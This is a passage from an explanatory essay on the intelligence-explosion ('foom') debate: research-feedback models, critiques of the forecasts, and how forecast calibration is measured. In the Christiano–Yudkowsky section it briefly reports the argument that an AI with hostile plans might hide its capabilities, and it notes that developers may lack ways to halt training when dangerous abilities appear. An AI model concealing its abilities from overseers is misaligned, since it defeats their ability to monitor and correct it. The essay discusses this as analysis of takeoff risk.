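They then assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, rather than computing power as such. Those models have grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. Under this assumption, the same data gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get more experiments.

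The first result leaves a software-only explosion possible, but the second nearly rules it out. The data are too weak to show which is right, because there are only 27 observations and the key quantity is partly a guess. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing power for research as for training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the version based on large experiments, this effectively assumes that the number of such experiments never changed. They say the resulting estimate could be badly wrong.

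The dispute greatly affects a forecast. Suppose someone thinks the two versions are equally likely, and gives acceleration a 60% chance under the first and 2% under the second. Her overall probability is 31%. She could not take the 60% from Davidson and Houlden, because they had already lowered r to allow for a shortage of experiments, so she would be counting part of the bottleneck twice. They also set the elasticity at exactly 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

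### Better researchers and more of them

The simple model treats a better AI as equivalent to more copies of a worse one. Tadepalli objects that this leads to the absurd conclusion that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore tracks two quantities. "Capability" is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" is how much work a given amount of computing power can do on those tasks. Each has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion to happen. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but research is still held up by the tasks that humans have to do. If capability improves alone, the same chips have to be divided among more and more tasks.

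Tadepalli estimated capability from METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Longer tasks make up a shrinking share of research work, and on the paper's central assumptions each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. This gives capability a value of 3.45, well above the threshold, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22. The value for efficiency is only 1.07.

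Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges of the underlying measurements. Efficiency passed the threshold in 56% of the draws, capability in 85% and both in 49%. Tadepalli notes that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The result still shows the risk of relying on one measure. Anyone who looked only at the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can do would be much too confident.

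Most of the uncertainty comes from efficiency. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The four estimates behind this input differ widely. The price of running AI at a fixed level of performance, after allowing for cheaper hardware, suggests a gain of 3.2 times a year. Using that estimate alone would give an efficiency value of about 1.4.

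The lowest of the four estimates comes from researchers who retrained old models with and without particular inventions. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from inventions whose benefit depends on the scale of computing power, leaving a factor of about 2.6 over eleven years. That remainder alone would put the efficiency value near 0.1. This estimate matters because the scenario holds computing power fixed, so gains that depended on growing scale may not continue.

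Tadepalli's model omits the computing power needed for experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both values exceed 1. It also doesn't separately account for AI becoming better than the best humans at choosing what to research, and it assumes AI never takes over research completely. Changing either of these could make an explosion more likely than the figures imply.

### Why acceleration is not yet foom

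If r is 1.2 and stays there, software in the simple model improves about five-million-fold over 25 months before a doubling takes as little as a week. A foom in the 2008 sense would occupy only the last few weeks, and only if nothing had slowed progress by then.

Several things would probably slow the acceleration. One is duplication, since twice as many researchers working side by side rarely get twice as much done. Another is the limited value of extra thinking without extra experiments. Davidson and Houlden allow for both factors, which don't change the threshold at r = 1 but together make the acceleration above it much gentler. With their median values and r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last, instead of 0.89 times. If the first doubling took three months, S would become infinite after more than seven years instead of 27 months.

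Software also has limits, since no program will make a pocket calculator as capable as a human expert. Davidson and Houlden guess that the limit lies between a million and ten quadrillion times beyond the first AI that can fully automate AI research. They assume that r falls steadily with each doubling, to zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from then on. If the limit is ten billion times away, this happens after software has improved only about 46-fold.

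Their scenario is nevertheless fast, and nearly all of the speed comes from a single jump at the start. They imagine an AI company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much labour. They considered several estimates of how much this would speed up software progress, including a survey of five researchers, and chose a median of 8 times, with a range from 2 to 32. In their median case, the feedback loop then shortens the doubling time by only a little over a tenth before r falls below 1. A person could therefore expect a year of dramatic progress while doubting that self-improvement feeds on itself much.

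They simulated many combinations of these values and reported the chance that software improvements alone would pack several years of ordinary AI progress into a shorter time:

| Ordinary progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These chances apply after AI has fully automated the research, if nobody pauses for safety checks or legal advice. Ten years of progress in four months is 30 times the usual pace, still far slower than foom in the 2008 sense. Davidson and Houlden think progress will not average 30 times the usual pace over a whole year without a radically new approach to AI. Their model leaves out both the possibility of such an approach and the possibility that the current one stops working, so they say it underestimates the chance of extreme results in both directions.

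Ord adds a more general obstacle, which he calls the generation time: how long it takes to get from one AI to the better one it helps to build. Equations like the one above treat improvement as continuous, but real developers have to design, train and test each new system. Ord proves that a quantity can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the generation time is fixed, this cannot happen, even if each generation is a bigger improvement than the last.

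A 1985 thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how this works. Suppose AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and after four years they would have completed infinitely many doublings. But if no doubling can take less than a month, the first five take almost four years, and after that the speed doubles once a month. Speed then increases more than 4,000-fold each year, but it never becomes infinite, and the growth rate stops rising.

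Fermi's reactor shows the same dependence on time. The threshold determines whether the reaction grows, and the delay between generations of neutrons determines whether that growth takes minutes or a fraction of a second. An r above 1 is evidence about the threshold. Predicting a takeoff lasting weeks also requires evidence that each round of improvement would take days or less, and training a large model has so far taken much longer than that.

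Ord argues that neither believers nor sceptics can settle whether growth will eventually explode by measuring returns over a limited stretch, because the answer depends on the whole course of the process. For example, an AI measure that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the next would be growing faster than exponentially, but that pattern would not reach infinity in finite time. Measured returns above 1 are some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 are some evidence against it, but the estimates are too noisy and too close to 1 to justify much confidence. Ord also warns against taking comfort from this, because even a one-off tenfold speed-up in research would bring a decade of progress each year.

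### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, argues that the hypothesis rests on unsupported growth assumptions. It requires AI to become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses people. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. He gives several reasons to expect growth to slow instead: good ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical limits eventually stop any kind of growth. He adds that in fields such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

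The growing difficulty of finding ideas does not by itself prove that growth must slow, because r already takes it into account. Bloom and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as it had four decades earlier, in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled a little over four times, while the number of components on a chip doubled about twenty times, which implies an r of around 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but the returns were still far above the threshold. Chips differ from software in many ways, and chip makers also had growing budgets for equipment, so this is weak evidence about the value of r for AI.

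The chess argument depends on the choice of scale. Ord notes that chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent. A program whose rating rises by the same amount each year improves linearly when measured by rating and exponentially when measured by odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, which equally weakens Thorstad's claim that gains in intelligence are merely linear and a foom believer's claim that they are exponential.

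Thorstad's argument about how long the growth has to last is stronger. Estimates of r come from software that people have already built, but a long explosion requires r to stay above 1 through dozens of further doublings, and no one has evidence about r in that range. Davidson and Houlden estimate where the limits lie by starting from a rough comparison between training an AI and a human lifetime of learning, and they call the remaining uncertainty massive.

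But a claim can lack support without being improbable. A sceptic who wants to move from Thorstad's objection to a credence of 1% in any sustained acceleration would need evidence that r is already below 1 or soon will be, and the same shortage of data makes that hard to show. Davidson and Houlden's model assumes that r declines steadily, and they say this assumption could be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

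## The charge of overconfidence and the replies

Thorstad argues that believers lack evidence for the growth they predict. Other critics go further and argue that foom is improbable, citing a pattern in the history of technology or a list of conditions that would rarely all hold at once. Believers have answered both kinds of criticism, and some have accused the sceptics of overconfidence in return.

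### The history of innovation

Hanson's main evidence against foom is the way technology has usually advanced. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he said that much depends on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few big jumps. Research finds that most innovation consists of many small improvements, with an occasional larger one. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives, for example, have risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. Academic citations follow a similar pattern in every field, since the most-cited papers receive only a small share of the total. Hanson accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a lump, but he thought computing had produced comparable lumps throughout the previous 70 years.

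If AI advances in this way, no single discovery is likely to put one project far ahead of its rivals. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked how a small project could become better at software innovation than the rest of the world combined, given that everyone else is already trying as hard as they can.

Yudkowsky replies that past trends depended on human minds doing the research. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how he put this point to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected computer chips to keep improving at their usual pace even after machines surpassed people. Yudkowsky asked whether minds that think a million times as fast as humans, and so do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, would still need a year and a half to design the next generation of chips.

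The prospect of such fast researchers is a good reason to doubt that the old rate of progress would continue, but it doesn't establish what the new rate would be. Hanson made this complaint in the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to one of his 2023 posts. He wrote that his critics call his use of historical trends arbitrary but "offer no other basis for estimating such rates".

Hanson's evidence also counts more against one project leaving everyone else behind than against rapid acceleration across the whole industry, since many small improvements can arrive quickly. He told AI Impacts that the single-project scenario was possible, but less likely than Yudkowsky and others believed. He also named evidence that could change his mind, such as single innovations that had greatly improved a whole system, or important design differences between the brains of humans and other primates.

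### Reference class tennis

Hanson has also looked much further back, at how fast brains, populations and economies have grown. He divides this history into four periods, each with its own typical doubling time.

| What grew | Start of the period | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Population of human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | about 150 times |
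| Farming societies | 4700 BC | 860 years | about 270 times |
| Industrial economy | about AD 1730 | 58 years at first, now about 15 | about 57 times |

In 2008 he extrapolated from these figures to a future economy that doubles every week or two. Dividing today's doubling time of 15 years by each of the three past speed-ups gives between three weeks and three months. By 2023 he was writing of an economy that doubles "every few months or faster", after a transition lasting about a decade.

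The LessWrong forum contributor taw compared belief in an intelligence explosion with earlier beliefs that a new world was coming, which had supposedly been right 0% of the time. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky answered that he could just as well compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, when anyone who expected things to go on much as before would have been badly wrong.

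He called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". A reference class is the past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one, and he complained that the choice of class decides the answer. If one AI suddenly pulls far ahead of the rest of the world, people will say it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say it resembled the invention of farming, and if nothing happens, they will compare the excitement to the prophecies of Daniel.

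Yudkowsky accepted that reference classes work well in the right conditions. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had usually finished one day before. They would have made better forecasts by using that answer and ignoring their plans. This method relies on many past cases that resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other. Hanson's history has only three transitions, and AI differs greatly from all of them.

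Hanson objected in the comments that he had never treated his extrapolation as the end of the discussion. He added that everyone who reasons about the future uses abstractions, so people should ask how well each one has served earlier forecasters. "Intelligence" and "self-improving" are abstractions too, and Yudkowsky had not shown that forecasts based on them tend to succeed. Yudkowsky said he preferred to reason about causes and to make only "weak, vague predictions". But his example, that some AI will eventually foom by improving itself locally, was most of what the two men disagreed about.

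People trust reference classes largely because of forecasting research, and Kokotajlo thinks they misuse that research. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he listed methods he had heard people describe as taking the outside view, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the phrase involved a reference class. Evidence that reference classes improve forecasts does not show that distrusting strange ideas improves them, so he advised people to drop the phrase and name the method they were using.

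A later reviewer of the post disagreed, saying that the broad distinction between outside and inside views was real and had often improved the reviewer's judgements. Kokotajlo replied that nobody had shown that these methods are reliable because of what they have in common. Even if the reviewer is right, Kokotajlo's advice is useful here. Someone who says "the outside view is against foom" could be relying on the record of past inventions, a survey of experts or a feeling that the idea is absurd, and these deserve very different weights.

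If a sceptic's low credence in foom depends on one choice of reference class, and other reasonable choices would raise it a lot, the sceptic should be less sure. But a believer who rejects every reference class has only removed some evidence against foom and still needs evidence for it.

### Multiplying the assumptions

In his 2023 essay on AI fears, Hanson reached his figure of "much less than one percent" by counting the scenario's assumptions. He argues, as quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), that very lumpy advances are rare, as are technologies that improve many abilities at once and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A technology with all three features would be rarer still, and the scenario also requires other conditions about the AI's goals and its owners.

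One reader answered that the first two features probably go together, because an AI able to improve itself would be likely to advance quickly. Such dependence can greatly change the combined probability. If foom requires six independent steps and someone gives each a 70% chance, the probability of all six is 0.7⁶, or 12%. If the first step still has a 70% chance but each of the other five has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability is 0.7 × 0.9⁵, or 41%. If all six steps have a 90% chance given those before them, it is 53%.

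Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, from an explanatory website that Yudkowsky helped create, illustrates the danger with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures, he should then have had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

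Silver knew that he should estimate each probability assuming Trump had succeeded at the earlier stages. But if Trump had won four stages, most of the reasons for doubting him would have turned out to be wrong, and that is hard to imagine in advance. People also tend to choose middling probabilities, so multiplying them over enough stages will make almost anything look unlikely, and a sceptic can always add another stage. Arbital quotes Yudkowsky's advice to avoid the method altogether.

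That advice goes too far, because multiplying conditional probabilities is correct. Arbital itself allows that Silver's low starting estimate may have been reasonable. People go wrong by choosing the wrong numbers and by treating optional steps as necessary. Some of Hanson's steps, such as the change in the AI's goals, are needed for a disaster but not for a fast takeoff.

Hanson argued that a project undergoing foom would have to keep its key innovation from its rivals and solve enormous problems of internal coordination. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that a superintelligent system could build its own economy and coordinate itself easily. Hanson pointed out in the comments that superintelligence can't explain why the owners failed to notice the AI's early growth, since the AI would not yet be superintelligent. Another commenter suggested instead that developers had no good measure of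 dangerous abilities and no automatic way to halt training when a model acquired them. This explanation improves on the original reply because it relies only on conditions that would exist before the AI became superintelligent.

Believers also argue that foom could happen in several ways, so the failure of one route does not rule it out. Three independent routes with a 12% chance each give a 32% chance that at least one succeeds. But this method has a matching weakness, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* indicates. Someone who gives ten independent routes 7% each will arrive at 52%, but if the right figure for each was 2%, the answer should have been 18%. People find it as hard to judge whether 7% should be 2% as whether 70% should be 90%, so a long list of routes deserves the same suspicion as a long list of obstacles.

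### Doubts about a sudden jump

Christiano accepts that AI will probably speed up its own development, but he doubts the classic arguments that this will happen suddenly. He and Yudkowsky debated the question in late 2021, and Astral Codex Ten summarises the exchange. Christiano argues that whenever people can build something impressive, they could usually have built a slightly worse version a little earlier. A slightly worse version of a world-changing technology is still very valuable, so someone will build and use it. An AI that is mediocre at improving itself should therefore come before one that is excellent at it, and the world should already be changing fast by the time the excellent one arrives.

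Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase had little effect, but after the second, humans came to dominate the planet. If AI follows a similar course, most increases in scale will bring modest gains, but one will be transformative.

Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a few simple changes to their brains could have made them much better at it without evolution making those changes. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they ought to find such easy improvements early. Yudkowsky agreed that AI's path should look at least somewhat different from evolution's, but he saw no reason to conclude that a weaker system with a proportionately smaller effect on the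 world must come first. He pointed out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Part of this dispute is about what to measure. The blog illustrates Yudkowsky's view with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, but the same rate of improvement later takes it from 66 to 200 and changes everything in society. Christiano's test of a slow takeoff depends on economic output. Yudkowsky argued that output might lag behind ability, because governments can delay the use of technologies such as self-driving cars and an AI with hostile plans might hide how capable it has become.

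By the end, both men had returned to reference classes. Christiano cited ships, chess programs and the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky cited nuclear weapons, AlphaGo and the Wright brothers' aeroplane. The blog concludes that Christiano gave people good reason to put less weight on the comparison with chimpanzees. This weakens one argument for a sudden jump, but it is little evidence against fast self-improvement, because in the returns model growth can accelerate enormously without any break in the curve. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

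Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised a broader doubt in a 2020 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He thought the classic arguments about AI risk relied on loosely defined concepts, such as intelligence and goals, and that few people had examined them closely. They also tended to describe a single powerful system appearing in a world that otherwise looked much like the present. Garfinkel still wanted people to do much more work on the risks.

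*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* defends reasoning from abstract principles with a thought experiment about a 100-megaton nuclear bomb falling on New York. The bomb would break every trend in economic growth, but anyone who wanted to know whether it would kill all of humanity would work out the effects of the explosion rather than study those trends. The example shows that knowledge of causes can override a historical pattern. But physicists had tested their theories of nuclear explosions many times, and nobody has yet watched an AI improve itself from human ability to far beyond it. Garfinkel's objection therefore still applies to anyone nearly certain how that would go.

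### Whether a wider range is more humble

Critics often ask believers in foom to show humility by spreading their probability over more possibilities. Yudkowsky examined this request in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue with real and invented opponents. The dialogue is about when AGI will arrive, not how fast it will improve afterwards, but the reasoning applies to both.

One target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra for the foundation Open Philanthropy. The report compared the computing power needed for AGI with various biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs, and arrived at a median date of about 2050, with a wide range. In the dialogue, an invented character called Humbali notices that Yudkowsky expects AGI sooner and has concentrated his probability into fewer years. Humbali says that to the extent Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should spread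 his probability more evenly, which would move his median later.

Yudkowsky answers with the example of a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. By Humbali's standard it should be very humble, because its probability is spread far more thinly than Cotra's. But it implies about a 99% chance that nobody will build AGI within the next 1,000 years, which Humbali has to admit sounds overconfident. Spreading out a forecast moves probability from some outcomes to others, and the forecaster needs a reason for that as much as for any other change.

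The same problem arises with the length of a takeoff. Suppose two people say they know only that it would take between one day and 20 years. The first spreads her probability evenly over that range and gets a 0.4% chance of a takeoff in less than a month. The second spreads his evenly on a log scale, so that a takeoff of one to ten days is as likely as one of 100 to 1,000 days. He gets a 38% chance of the same outcome. Both have tried to be humble, but their answers differ almost a hundredfold because they chose different scales.

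Yudkowsky also argued that one person's ignorance is no reason for others to be equally unsure, because they may know more. That is true, but an outsider needs a way to tell knowledge from overprecision. Yudkowsky proposed that anyone whose model is good enough to date AGI should also be able to make bold predictions about the nearer future. The imagined representatives of Open Philanthropy ask why this doesn't apply to him, since his own expectations must also have a median. He replies that he has not tried to work out a median year, and that a wise forecaster would not expect such intuitive probabilities to be very good. This is candid, but it means nobody can check how well calibrated he is on the question.

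Later events gave each side some support. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in 2026, reports that Cotra modeled the computing power available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, as growing 3.6-fold a year. The real figure was about 10.7-fold, a gap that compounds to 230-fold after five years. Most of the error came from one input, the rate at which algorithms improve, which Cotra had said she had researched least. Her seemingly wide range gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as the typical forecaster now expects.

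Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, had warned that the model was overconfident because it treated several uncertain quantities as fixed. He wanted a wider range and could say which inputs needed it. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late. But one of his main reasons was that researchers would find a new approach to AI before then, and by 2026 progress was still coming from the existing approach. His argument against Humbali defeats a general demand for flatter forecasts, but it doesn't answer a critic who can identify a particular number that the forecaster has treated as better known than it is.

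### Overconfident pessimism

Sceptics can be overconfident too. In *Overconfident Pessimism* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser collected examples of experts who wrongly dismissed a technology in their own field. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", nine years before Fermi's reactor started up in Chicago.

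Muehlhauser thought that Wright had focused on how hard the problem was, seen no way to solve it, and mistaken his own ignorance for evidence that the solution was far off. Ignorance should widen a forecast in both directions. Muehlhauser had met scientists who agreed that the future is very hard to predict but still said confidently that some technology was more than fifty years away. Saying that something won't happen soon is as much a prediction as saying that it will, even if it can feel like ordinary scientific caution.

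He first accused these scientists of overconfidence, then withdrew the accusation in a note because he could not judge their calibration without knowing how their other predictions had turned out. His famous examples have the same limitation. One reader objected that they looked cherry-picked, and another asked how anyone could call people overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. The same objection applies to lists of failed predictions that AI would soon transform the world.

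Confident pessimism is sometimes justified. Mathematicians have proved that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass, and physicists understand the available sources of propulsion well enough to rule out travel near the speed of light any time soon. The case against foom in the 2008 sense is a little like these, because each new system takes time to train and test. No known obstacle of this kind rules out an acceleration over several years.

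A credence below 1% also leaves little room for error in the reasoning behind it. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that, if sound, makes a takeoff of under a year impossible. Without the argument, she would give such a takeoff a 20% chance. To stay below 1%, she must be more than 95% sure that the argument is sound. A low credence is easier to justify for a more detailed scenario. If she would give Hanson's full list of conditions only a 3% chance without her argument, she could allow a one-in-three chance that the argument is mistaken and still be at 1%.

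The same calculation applies to people who believe in foom. Suppose someone has an argument that, if sound, makes a fast takeoff certain, and he would put the chance at 30% if the argument failed. To be 95% confident of a fast takeoff, he has to be about 93% sure the argument is sound. Few arguments about an event that has never happened deserve that much trust, and informed people have found serious faults in all the main arguments for and against foom.

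## How calibration is measured and what experiments find

Researchers measure how far off people's confidence is by comparing many stated probabilities with what actually happened. A weak step in someone's argument doesn't show how large the error was. Psychologists have made such comparisons with laboratory tasks since the 1950s, and weather forecasters have made them for more than a century. These methods suit people who make many checkable forecasts, whereas foom is a single event that may never happen.

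### Calibration curves and hit rates

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes how to draw a calibration curve. The researcher collects many probabilities for claims that turn out true or false, and groups similar ones, such as all those from 60% to 69%. The researcher then plots the share of claims in each group that were true against the group's average stated probability. A calibrated person's points lie along the diagonal. If claims given 90% come true only 70% of the time, that point lies below the diagonal, a sign of overconfidence. At the low end of the scale, overconfidence puts points above the diagonal, because claims given 10% come true more than 10% of the time.

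For a quantity such as the length of a takeoff, researchers ask people for a range and count how often such ranges contain the true value. *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991) explains a common method. The person gives one figure with a 25% chance of being too high and another with a 25% chance of being too low. These form a 50% range, which should contain the true value half the time. Limits set at 1% and 99% form a 98% range. Researchers call a true value outside that range a "surprise", which happens to a calibrated person 2% of the time.

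Good calibration does not require much knowledge. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which days will be wet. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes the general point that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they needn't be informative. Hit rates have the same weakness, since someone could be right nine times in ten by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one.

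### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both calibration and knowledge. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. (Some researchers add up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure below.)

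Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to 100 claims and 70 of them come true. Each true claim scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so her average is

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

If she had said 70% each time, the average would have been

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

The difference, 0.04, is the square of her calibration error, 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. In general, if someone states the probability p for a group of claims and a share q of them come true, the average score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term depends only on the claims, and the second is zero when p equals q, so a forecaster who wants a good score should state what she really believes. Someone who had said 50% for all 100 claims would also have scored 0.25, so the forecaster's overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of knowing that the claims were more likely true than false.

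In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the Brier score for a whole set of forecasts into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base-rate term

Each part is simple to calculate after grouping the forecasts by stated probability.

- Miscalibration is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its claims that came true, averaged over all the forecasts.
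- Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the share for the whole set, averaged in the same way. It is large when the forecaster has separated likely claims from unlikely ones.
- The base-rate term is the overall share of true claims multiplied by the share of false ones. A person who knew only the overall share, and stated it every time, would get this score.

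Suppose the forecaster also assigns 10% to another 100 claims, and 30 of them come true. Half of all 200 claims are then true. The table compares her with two other people who judge the same claims.

| Stated probabilities | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base-rate term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 50% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

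The people in the first two rows have equal discrimination, meaning they are equally good at telling likely claims from unlikely ones. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that miscalibration is the amount a forecaster's Brier score would fall if someone replaced each of her stated probabilities with the share of claims that came true at that level. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that this correction can always fix calibration, in principle, but cannot improve discrimination. If the claims that a believer in foom rates at 90% usually come true about 70% of the time, her forecasts are still useful to anyone who knows to make that adjustment.

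Murphy designed his split for repeated forecasts of the same kind of event, such as rain. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that it works badly when the questions cover different topics, because the choice of which answer counts as "yes" is then arbitrary. In the example above, reversing the wording of the 100 unlikely claims turns them into claims that the forecaster gives 90%, of which 70 come true. Her Brier score is still 0.25, but her discrimination drops from 0.04 to zero, although her beliefs have not changed. Merkle and Hartman suggest averaging the results over many ways of arranging the answers. Sets of questions about AI mix company valuations with test scores and laws, so their discrimination figures need this kind of care.

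The logarithmic score, the other common measure, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Again, lower is better. With natural logarithms, the 100 claims given 90% score 0.76 on average. The forecaster would have scored 0.61 by saying 70%, and someone who knew nothing and said 50% each time would have scored 0.69, so by this measure the forecaster did worse than someone who knew nothing.

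The two scores differ most for extreme probabilities. If an event happens, a person who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, and a person who gave it one in a million gets almost 1. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 13.8. Anyone who gave the event no chance gets an infinite logarithmic score, and people sometimes make that mistake. In a stock market study that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, participants divided their probability among five possible price movements. They put all of it on one movement in only 40 of 7,896 forecasts, but were right in only 12 of them.

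### How many outcomes a test needs

Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to many independent claims, and a critic suspects that only 75% of such claims come true. The critic wants at most a 5% risk of wrongly accusing a calibrated forecaster, and an 80% chance of catching one whose true hit rate is 75%. The usual approximation for the number of forecasts is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / (0.9 − 0.75)]² ≈ 33

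The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much each hit rate varies by chance, and the divisor is the gap the critic is trying to detect. The critic would call the forecaster overconfident if seven or more of the 33 claims were wrong. A calibrated forecaster has about a 4% chance of failing this test, and the overconfident one has about a 75% chance. This is slightly below the 80% target because the number of misses must be a whole number.

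This is enough to detect a fairly large error at one level of confidence, but measuring a whole calibration curve takes much more data. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says 20% when she should say 35%, and 80% when she should say 70%. On a test of 100 questions, she had up to a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated.

The claims must also be independent. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that people who don't learn earlier outcomes can expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Forecasts about AI tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between each pair of outcomes were just 0.1, 33 forecasts would estimate the hit rate about as precisely as eight independent ones. Even thousands would do no better than ten independent ones, so no number of such forecasts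 could pass the critic's test.

Foom would provide only one outcome for measuring calibration, and surveying thousands of researchers wouldn't add more, because the same event would test all their forecasts. Lichtenstein and colleagues similarly warn about experiments that ask many people only a few questions, since one misleading question can make everyone look overconfident.

A single outcome can still be strong evidence about whom to trust. Suppose one person gives foom a 90% chance by some agreed date and another gives it 1%. If foom happens by then, the outcome favours the believer by 90 to 1. An onlooker who had thought the sceptic nine times as reliable should now think the believer ten times as reliable. If it doesn't happen by then, the outcome favours the sceptic by 99 to 10, or about 10 to 1. The sceptic would lose more credibility by being wrong because 1% is further from even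 odds than 90%.

But neither result would show whether either person was calibrated. The believer's calibration curve would have only one point, at 100% or 0%, whereas a calibrated forecaster's 90% claims should come true about 90% of the time. Evidence about calibration has to come from other questions, which is why laboratory research matters here.

### Overconfidence in the laboratory

In a typical experiment, participants choose between two answers to each question. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe one in which 40 members of the armed forces answered 50 general knowledge questions, such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970. For each, they chose an answer and stated how likely it was to be right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. They were substantially overconfident. Staff at an Oregon research institute who answered the same questions, and British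 students who answered different ones, produced very similar calibration curves.

The errors are often moderate. In another study, undergraduates read 200 personality profiles and judged whether each came from a psychiatric or a medical patient. They were right 70% of the time and 78% confident on average. Overconfidence also isn't universal. Before President Nixon visited China and Russia, 150 Israeli students estimated the chances of 15 possible events, such as a meeting with Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. They had no special training and no expertise in foreign affairs, yet their curve stayed close to the diagonal, except at the ends of the scale and for a dip at 70%. Fifteen events are few, but they tested real forecasts, while most of the other experiments used quiz questions.

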